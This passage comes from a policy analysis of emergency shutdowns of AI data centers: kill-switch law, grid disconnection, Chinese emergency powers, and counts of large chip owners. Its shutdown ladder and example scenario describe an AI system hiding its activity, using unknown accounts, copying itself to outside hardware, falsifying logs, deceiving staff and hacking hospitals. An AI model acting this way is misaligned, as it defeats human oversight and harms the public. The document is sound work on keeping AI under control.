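Some of the people subject to such a power accept it in principle. Rozenshtein quotes an essay in which Amodei argued that the government should be able to block a frontier model if outside assessors find its risks unacceptable, with protection against political favoritism. War on the Rocks similarly calls for one process for all frontier developers, better insulated from political pressure than the present one. Such a process would also make a halt easier, because companies that know the rules in advance have less to dispute when the order comes. But an outside assessment takes time, so an emergency version would have to let officials act first and review the decision within days.

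### Why cutting the power would be slow

If a company will not or cannot stop its machines, the obvious alternative is to cut their electricity. Colgan and colleagues, in their Brown University report, place this last on a ladder of six responses because it is the costliest and least precise:

| Step | Action | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detect and monitor | Developer, or the company using the model | The AI system hides what it is doing, or nobody is watching closely |
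| 2 | Disconnect it from the network and revoke its credentials | Developer, cloud company | The system has accounts that nobody knows about |
| 3 | Shut down the model | Developer | Copies run on machines outside the developer's control |
| 4 | Shut down the facility | Data center operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised |
| 5 | Force a network disconnection | Internet carriers and exchanges, data center operator | One missed connection is enough, and the legal powers are unsuitable or untested |
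| 6 | Disconnect the site from the grid | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the system has compute abroad |

Officials would need the last step only if the earlier ones failed. Colgan and colleagues list four reasons this could happen: the developer is unwilling to act, the developer is unable to act, the AI system has compromised the developer's tools, or people take too long to agree that control has been lost. These reasons are not independent, because a capable system could cause all four at once by deceiving staff or falsifying the monitoring data.

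The report illustrates this with a mid-sized firm that licenses a frontier model, adapts it for cyber operations and runs it in a data center where it rents space. The agent breaks into a few hundred organizations, including hospitals and utilities, and sends the firm false logs. The model's developer controls neither the adapted agent nor its hardware. The AI Kill Switch Act would probably fail here too, because the firm would be unlikely to earn $500 million from the system and the developer could not carry out an order. Somebody would have to turn to the data center's operator.

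Electricity law offers little help. According to Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026), grid rules were not written for a case in which an industrial site might need to be disconnected suddenly because of something its computers are doing far away. The best-known federal emergency power, section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, is meant to keep electricity flowing. It lets the Department of Energy order temporary connections of power plants or transmission lines during a war or an emergency (Klass and Owen, *The President and the Power Grid*, 2026). In May 2025, a week before a Michigan coal plant was due to close, the department used this power to keep it open.

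A federal order in October 2026 came closer to taking data centers off the grid. It allowed a power distributor to tell large customers to switch to their backup supplies if necessary, according to *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres* (Combs, 2026). The order was meant to prevent blackouts, and a data center that follows such an instruction keeps its chips running on its own generators.

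Colgan and colleagues conclude that the courts are the realistic way to compel a shutdown. In an urgent case, a federal judge can issue a temporary order within a day. But the government's lawyers would first need to identify a law the data center was breaking or a power the government was entitled to use. They could prepare this argument before any emergency.

The legal obstacles may matter less than the report suggests, because large companies often obey a doubtful order first and dispute it later. The owner of the Michigan plant complied at once. The cost soon passed $100 million, and the courts are still deciding who should pay it. Anthropic withdrew its models before anyone had tested the June letter in court. Colgan and colleagues expect officials to disregard legal limits in a civilizational emergency. They are concerned instead about moderately dangerous systems, for which nobody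 would want to break the law.

Speed matters in either case because the system may be able to copy itself elsewhere while officials work on the order. Colgan and colleagues accept that cutting power is unlikely to work against an agent that can move faster than people can detect and respond to it.

### Would utilities be a shorter list than chip owners?

In the United States, the site data include 23 sites that had reached 100,000 H100e or probably had, in at least 14 states. Most utilities serve one state or part of one, and the two Nebraska sites, in Omaha and Lincoln, have separate public utilities. Officials would therefore have to reach at least about 15 utilities to cut power to these sites, compared with eight chip owners. Google could stop its six sites in this group with one decision, but cutting their power would take at least five utilities. There are fewer regional grid operators,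 but they normally tell utilities how much demand to drop and do not choose individual customers.

Backup power makes a call to the utility even less useful. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which data centers lost their grid connection and kept running. These are probably the same events that *3 GW Off PJM, Again* (Savalia, 2026) describes. In 2026, data centers cut their demand on PJM, the grid that serves much of the eastern United States, by 3 gigawatts within seconds, and a similar event happened in 2024. Three gigawatts is more than twice the IT power of Colossus 2. Such sudden drops also endanger the grid, so a halt that reaches many sites should reduce their load in stages if there is time.

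Some future data centers will have no utility that could cut their power in an emergency. Amazon is developing a 7.6 GW gas-powered data center in West Texas without a grid connection, and Microsoft and Chevron are developing one of about 2 GW nearby, according to *Keep Data Centers On The Grid* (Pomerantz, 2026). Congress could encourage more such sites through the GRID Act, which Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced in February 2026. The bill would require data centers to have their own power source so that they do not raise other customers' bills, but it would also make utilities less useful as a backup way to halt computing.

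In China, by contrast, two state-owned companies, State Grid and China Southern Power Grid, supply electricity to almost all of the mainland. A third, owned by the regional government, supplies western Inner Mongolia, including Huawei's campus at Horinger. These three companies could therefore cut grid power to nearly every large cluster in the country, though backup generators would delay the effect there too.

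### What Chinese emergency law provides

China's leaders treat AI as a possible source of national emergencies. In April 2025, Xi Jinping called for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems for AI. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) reports that the National Emergency Response Plan, released in February 2025, lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as dangers that need broad monitoring and prevention.

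Under the Emergency Response Law, authorities handle an emergency in four phases: they prepare, watch for warning signs, respond and rebuild. In September 2025, TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, issued guidelines that apply these phases to generative AI. TC260 sorted incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and asked AI providers to prepare, monitor continuously and act quickly.

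The law's general powers would be more useful for a halt than anything specific to AI. During an accident or disaster, governments may restrict the use of equipment, close premises and suspend business activities that could make the harm worse. During a public security incident, they may control the electricity supply to a defined area. It is unclear which category an out-of-control AI system would fall under, but officials could use either set of powers to stop a data center without first getting a court's permission.

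The State Council, China's cabinet, leads the response to the gravest emergencies, and local governments handle smaller ones. Several bodies below the State Council could pass instructions to owners:

- **The Cyberspace Administration** regulates public AI services and already deals with ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu.
- **The industry ministry** oversees telecom networks and commercial data centers.
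- **The state assets commission** supervises the three telecom carriers on behalf of the central government.
- **Provincial and city governments** control many of the smaller computing centers.

In China, as in the United States, rules written for AI apply to companies that provide AI services and rarely mention companies that only own chips. The 2023 rules from China's Cyberspace Administration require providers to register models that could influence public opinion and to pass a security assessment. A company that trains a model only for its own use may not have registered it. Zhang and colleagues find that most existing rules target harmful content and security problems, and that mechanisms for preventing a catastrophe remain underdeveloped.

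### Is China nearly one decision-maker?

One government order could probably replace separate decisions by China's largest compute owners. Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and Huawei depend on the government's goodwill for much of their business, and none of them is likely to defy an order from the State Council in an emergency. The state owns the telecom carriers and the grid companies. Seventeen AI companies, including Baidu, Alibaba, DeepSeek and ByteDance, have also signed safety commitments under a state-backed industry alliance, though these do not commit them to stop on request.

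Carrying out such an order would involve many more people. Officials would have to work through several ministries and provinces, which may not have the same information about where the chips are. For example, two national agencies published totals for AI compute this summer that are hard to reconcile. A city that borrowed to build a computing center might also act more slowly than Beijing wants, although most of these centers are too small to matter for training.

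China's ban on bitcoin mining is the closest precedent for an emergency compute halt. In May 2021 a State Council committee called for a crackdown, and Inner Mongolia, Xinjiang, Sichuan and other regions closed their mines on different dates over the following weeks. Researchers at the University of Cambridge estimated that China's share of global bitcoin mining fell from over 40 percent in May to almost nothing in July, but had returned to about a fifth by September, mostly because miners operated in secret. One central decision was therefore enough to stop most of the mining, but it took weeks, and a large part later resumed.

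The comparison is imperfect because miners had time to relocate, a strong reason to hide, and machines that work well in small groups. An AI training cluster is harder to move or conceal, and officials would act more urgently against a grave danger than in a financial crackdown. But a single server running a copied model would be about as easy to hide as a few mining machines.

Smuggled chips are the hardest part of the count, because Beijing cannot send an order to owners it has not identified. By Epoch AI's median estimate, smuggled chips made up about a third of the compute in China at the end of 2025. Officials could trace some of them through electricity use, the national monitoring platform or the dealers who sold them, but probably not within the first hours. A public order to all owners would reach some of the rest, but it would also warn anyone who wanted to keep their chips running.

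## How fast is the number of actors changing?

In January 2025, three companies each owned a US data center with at least 100,000 H100e. By November 2026, eight did, and sites now under construction would bring the number to about ten by January 2028. However, ownership of the world's AI compute has become more concentrated. According to Epoch AI, the five hyperscalers held 63 percent of it in early 2024 and 71 percent at the end of 2025, the latest date in Epoch's series.

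Companies other than the hyperscalers are gaining AI compute even as their share of it falls, because the world's total is growing so fast. Epoch AI estimates that this total tripled in 2025, which implies that it was about 6.7 million H100e at the end of 2024. Even if these companies still had 37 percent of it then, they had only 2.5 million H100e. A year later they had 29 percent, or almost 6 million H100e.

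### Counting owners at each size

Epoch AI's June table lists one US owner with a site of at least 100,000 H100e in January 2025, six in January 2026 and eight in June 2026. Globaia's copy of the site data from September raises the January 2025 count to three because of revised data about existing sites, not new construction. It adds a site in Hillsboro, Oregon, which Meta probably owns and which had about 124,000 H100e by November 2024. It also raises the estimate for Google's site in Papillion, Nebraska, from 80,000 to 100,556 H100e.

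The September data also differ from the June table on Lake Mariner, which the table lists as one site with Fluidstack as the chip owner. The September data divide it between Core42, a subsidiary of the Abu Dhabi company G42, with 72,000 H100e, and an entity called AI XPV Platform, with 59,000. Neither had 100,000 in September, so only seven companies met that threshold. AI XPV Platform became the eighth when its second building began to open at the end of October. Its listed investors are Google and the investment firm Blackstone. If Google can direct it, AI XPV Platform is not an independent decision-maker and the count is still seven.

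The next table shows how many companies are known to own at least one US site of each size. The counts for sites that will exceed about 550,000 H100e come from the June table and Epoch AI's November figures. The counts for smaller sites come mainly from the September data.

| Minimum site size (H100e) | End of January 2025 | End of January 2026 | November 30, 2026 | End of January 2028 (projected) |
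|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 5 | 7 | 11 | 13 |
| 100,000 | 3 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| 250,000 | 0 | 6 | 7 or 8 | 10 |
| 500,000 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| Half of the largest site | 4 | 6 | 5 | 2 |

The two new names in the 2028 column are SoftBank and Cipher Digital. SoftBank is building a site for OpenAI in Lordstown, Ohio, which should open in March 2027 with about 546,000 H100e. Cipher's Barber Lake site in Texas should reach 234,000 H100e at the end of December 2026. The September data list Cipher as the owner, but Cipher is a landlord, and the chips will probably be Google-designed TPUs for Anthropic. If AI XPV Platform turns out to own them, the projected number of actors at the 100,000 H100e threshold drops to nine.

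The projection is much weaker at 500,000 H100e, because CoreWeave, AI XPV Platform and SoftBank would each pass that size with a single site of 505,000 to 546,000 H100e. If all three sites end up 10 percent smaller than planned, the count stays at six.

The table leaves out sites whose chip owner is unknown. The largest group of these is three neighboring campuses near Richmond, Virginia, run by the data center company QTS. None was in the June table. In September they had about 243,000, 183,000 and 175,000 H100e, or about 600,000 in total, almost as much as Google's largest site. By January 2028, at least seven US sites above 100,000 H100e may have no confirmed chip owner, though Epoch AI has guessed that Meta is the owner at two of them. If each of the other five had a different new owner, the count would be 15 instead of ten. This is unlikely, because the customer for a whole campus is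 usually a hyperscaler.

### Counting only the owners near the top

A fixed threshold suits a halt meant to stop any cluster above a size known to be dangerous. If the danger comes only from the most advanced training runs, a threshold that rises with the size of the largest site may be more useful.

On this measure, the number of owners is no longer growing. In early November, the threshold was half the capacity of the largest site, or about 556,000 H100e, and all six of the biggest owners had a site that large. By the end of the month, the estimate for Colossus 2 had risen from 1.11 million to 1.475 million H100e, which raised the threshold to about 738,000. Google, with 637,000 at Pryor, fell below it even though it had not switched off any chips.

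By January 2028, only Meta and Google would remain. Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana is due to have 3.7 million H100e at the start of that year, which would put the threshold at 1.85 million. Google's Goodnight site in Texas should just exceed it with 2 million. But the result depends heavily on Hyperion and on QTS Cedar Rapids, which is due to reach 3.5 million in November 2027. If both are late, Goodnight becomes the largest site, the threshold falls to 1 million, and four or five owners qualify. The projection also leaves Colossus 2 at its present size, which seems unlikely because its owner tripled its compute this year.

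### How reliable are the projections?

Epoch AI's projections have had mixed results so far. Its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* forecast that Colossus 2 would have 1.4 million H100e in 2026, and Colossus 2 had slightly more than that by the end of November. The June table was also right about Abilene and New Carlisle.

Other sites are well behind schedule. The June table listed Meta's Prometheus as reaching 1 million H100e by October 1, but Epoch AI's figure for November 30 was 770,000. QTS Cedar Rapids was due to open in mid-November with 990,000, which would have made it the third-largest site in the world, but it was not among the top five two weeks later. The worst delay is at Amazon's Madison Mega Site in Mississippi. In June, Epoch AI expected it to have about 510,000 H100e by September 2026. By September, the expected date was March 2028, because satellite images showed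 only faint outlines of three of the buildings.

Delays like these would have little effect on the count at 100,000 H100e. Even if SoftBank's site opened ten months late and Cipher's a year late, both would be running by the end of January 2028. Three more owners are due to pass 500,000 H100e between March and June 2027, and they would still count if they were about eight months late. The count at 1 million is more sensitive to delays, because Google and Microsoft would reach that size only in October and November 2027.

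Missing sites are a more serious problem. The database grew from 86 sites in mid-September to 99 at the end of November, and Epoch AI still estimates that it covers less than half of the world's AI compute. The historical counts will therefore probably rise as researchers find older sites, just as the January 2025 count did.

The data also contain few projects that would open after 2028. Compute at the tracked sites worldwide would rise from 13.9 million H100e in September 2026 to about 52 million in January 2028 and 64 million a year later, and then stay flat. Globaia's *The Build-out* warns that this plateau reflects the edge of the dataset and is not a forecast. New owners are therefore absent after 2028 only because their projects are not yet far enough along to appear in the data.

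### Why a fixed size gets easier to reach

The record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The latest figures fit this trend, with the record rising from 100,000 H100e in September 2024 to 1.475 million in November 2026, or almost four doublings. The record for power doubles only every ten months, according to Epoch AI. Per year, compute at the largest site grows about 3.3-fold and power about 2.3-fold. Compute grows faster because chips do over 40 percent more computing per watt each year.

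Better chips let smaller companies build what only the leaders could build before. In September 2024, Colossus 1 needed 100,000 H100 chips and 139 MW to reach 100,000 H100e, and it cost about $5.3 billion by Epoch AI's cost model. SoftBank's Lordstown site will use Rubin, Nvidia's newest generation of chips. At the site's planned ratio of chips to power, 100,000 H100e needs about 11,300 chips, 39 MW and $1.5 billion. That cost may be too low, because the model assumes the same price per watt for every chip, but a medium-sized neocloud with one large contract could afford even twice as much.

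This will also make the site data less complete. With Rubin chips, a site at the database's usual US cutoff of about 100 MW would hold about 255,000 H100e, so a new owner could have twice the 100,000 H100e threshold and still not appear. Counts of owners above that threshold were fairly reliable in 2026 but will miss more owners each year unless researchers lower the cutoff.

### New owners, mergers and failures

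AI labs are among the likely new chip owners, since Anthropic has ordered its own TPUs and OpenAI may buy chips too. A lab that buys chips becomes a new owner, but officials would already have it on their list of tenants. The number of companies to call may even fall, because officials would not need to go through a cloud company to reach the lab's machines.

Labs that rent chips are spreading their work over more owners. OpenAI signed with Google in 2025 and with Amazon in February 2026. Anthropic added CoreWeave in April and SpaceXAI in May. Meta, which owns more chips than either lab rents, has also signed large cloud contracts with Google, Oracle and CoreWeave since late 2025. If one of these developers refused to stop, officials would have to reach more chip owners than they would have a year earlier.

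The same few labs are also using more of the world's compute. OpenAI's power capacity tripled in both 2024 and 2025, from 0.2 to 1.9 GW, and its compute roughly quadrupled each year. In an illustration by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20 percent of the world's AI compute and grow a third faster than the total. They would have 40 percent after two and a half years and about 80 percent after five. If anything like this happens, a handful of labs will be able to stop most AI chips, even while the number of companies that own the chips keeps rising.

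More new owners like SoftBank and AI XPV Platform may appear. Epoch AI found in June that the hyperscalers' capital spending was on track to overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. Companies that can no longer pay for chips from their own income have to borrow or bring in investors, who often prefer to put their money into a separate company that owns the chips. Each such company could become another legal owner, but whether it is also another decision-maker depends on who can order its staff to turn the machines off.

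The merger of SpaceX and xAI in early 2026 put xAI's chips under the management of a much larger company. It did not reduce the number of large owners, because SpaceX had no known AI cluster of comparable size. An older consolidation did reduce the number of owners, but only in counts that use a low size threshold. The Atlanta cluster of about 11,500 H100e began as an investment by X Corp, the company behind the social network X, and now also belongs to SpaceXAI.

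Another merger failed in October 2025, when Core Scientific's shareholders voted down a July agreement for CoreWeave, its tenant, to buy the company for about $9 billion in shares. The deal would not have changed the number of chip owners, but it would have removed a separate facility operator, and so a backup contact, at several CoreWeave sites, including Denton, the largest.

CoreWeave is growing quickly despite its debt. Its site in Ellendale, North Dakota, had 93,000 H100e in September and should reach 300,000 around the end of the year. No neocloud with a known site above 100,000 H100e has failed so far, but one that depends on loans could fail if its customers cut back or interest costs rise. A customer such as Microsoft might then buy its chips, reducing the number of owners, or lenders might sell them to several smaller companies, increasing it. For some weeks before a sale, a court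 or an administrator might have to approve major decisions, and it might be unclear who could order a shutdown.

### Is the number of owners in China rising too?

The list of large Chinese sites has changed several times this year, mainly because researchers revised their estimates. By September, Alibaba's Zhangbei site had fallen below 100,000 H100e and Huawei's Horinger campus had joined the list with 117,000. Horinger then fell below the threshold too, because an update moved the opening of one building from February to December 2026.

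The September data also include a site that would raise the number of known owners in China with more than 100,000 H100e from zero to one. VNET, a data center company, has a campus in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia, with an estimated 123,000 H100e and 221 MW since December 2025. Globaia lists VNET as the owner and ByteDance as a speculative user.

This estimate is doubtful. It assumes the campus has about 161,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, a fifth of Huawei's 2025 output. ByteDance reportedly bought almost no Huawei chips that year, so if ByteDance is the user, the campus probably holds other chips. With Nvidia H20s and the same compute per megawatt as Zhangbei, it would have only about 42,000 H100e. VNET may also own only the buildings. The campus is due to grow to 388,000 H100e by September 2027, but that figure also assumes Huawei chips. The additional chips would take about 30 percent of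 Huawei's 2026 output.

**The shift from Nvidia to Huawei** limits the number of very large owners. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. Together they equal about 880,000 H100s, or 60 percent of Colossus 2, enough to fill eight sites of 100,000 H100e. But Huawei has many customers, including state-owned carriers, so the number of owners with 30,000 H100e is more likely to rise than the number with 100,000.

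A shortage of memory may slow this further. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacked memory chips placed next to the processor. Huawei has relied on a foreign stock of it that Epoch AI expects to run out this year. If Huawei has only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028, though more smuggled memory would ease the shortage. Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, also has about half the 8-bit speed of an H100, so a cluster equivalent to 100,000 H100s needs about 200,000 of them.

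**The US rule of November 19, 2026** works in the opposite direction, at least as written. It requires licenses for advanced AI chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule is meant to close a gap in the export controls that let Chinese labs rent Nvidia chips abroad that they were not allowed to import. The labs expect the rule to hurt them. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely, according to The Business Times's *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

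Chinese companies that lose capacity abroad will want more at home. ChinaTalk estimates that they were renting about 1 million H100e abroad at the end of 2025, more than Huawei will produce in 2026, so most of that capacity cannot move to China soon. Labs without their own chips will probably turn to Alibaba, Huawei and the other large clouds, which would add tenants but not owners. Some may instead buy smuggled chips, which would add owners that neither government can easily identify. The rule is only weeks old, so there is no evidence yet of either effect.

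**State-led consolidation** has not visibly reduced the number of owners. The chip designer Hygon and the server maker Sugon, which has links to the Chinese Academy of Sciences, announced a merger in May 2025 and abandoned it that December. The merger would have combined two suppliers rather than two major owners of clusters. The central government has also been planning a national network through which local computing centers can sell spare capacity. If one body assigns the work at hundreds of centers, officials could stop much of that work by contacting that body alone, even though each center would still own its chips.

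With these changes, the number of Chinese owners with more than 30,000 H100e will probably rise slowly, and the number with more than 100,000 will probably change little before 2028. Nobody can give a yearly rate, because estimates for individual sites have changed by more than the growth they are meant to measure.

### How quickly would a contact list go out of date?

For the United States, the earlier table gives a rough yearly rate at each size:

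| Minimum site size (H100e) | Owners added per year, January 2025 to November 2026 | Expected per year until January 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| 100,000 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| 250,000 | 3.8 to 4.4 | 1.7 to 2.6 |
| 500,000 | 3.3 | 2.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.1 | 2.6 |
| Half of the largest site | 1.1 added, 0.5 removed | 0.9 added, 3.4 removed |

No owner has dropped off the list at any fixed size since January 2025. The expected rates at 30,000 and 100,000 H100e are almost certainly too low, because small projects that will open in late 2027 may not have broken ground yet, and many will never be large enough to be included in the database.

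A January 2026 list of owners above 100,000 H100e would have missed two of the eight owners above that size in November, CoreWeave and AI XPV Platform. A January list of owners above 500,000 H100e would have been empty, but six companies passed that size within ten months. All six were already above 100,000 in January. Officials who care only about very large sites should therefore keep a list with a much lower threshold, since it already includes most of the companies that will own such sites a year later.

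Even then, a yearly update would be too slow. Oracle's Abilene site went from 130,000 to 509,000 H100e in eight months. Tenants can change even faster. Anthropic announced on May 6 that it would rent all of Colossus 1, and it was probably running its models there by June. An official using an April list in June would have called SpaceXAI about Anthropic's work.

New owners are easier to anticipate, because constructing a building takes longer than signing a contract. SoftBank will go from no known US site to 546,000 H100e when a single building opens, but workers began clearing the land in October 2025, almost 17 months before the expected opening. Officials who check construction sites every few months would usually have a year or more to find out whom to call.
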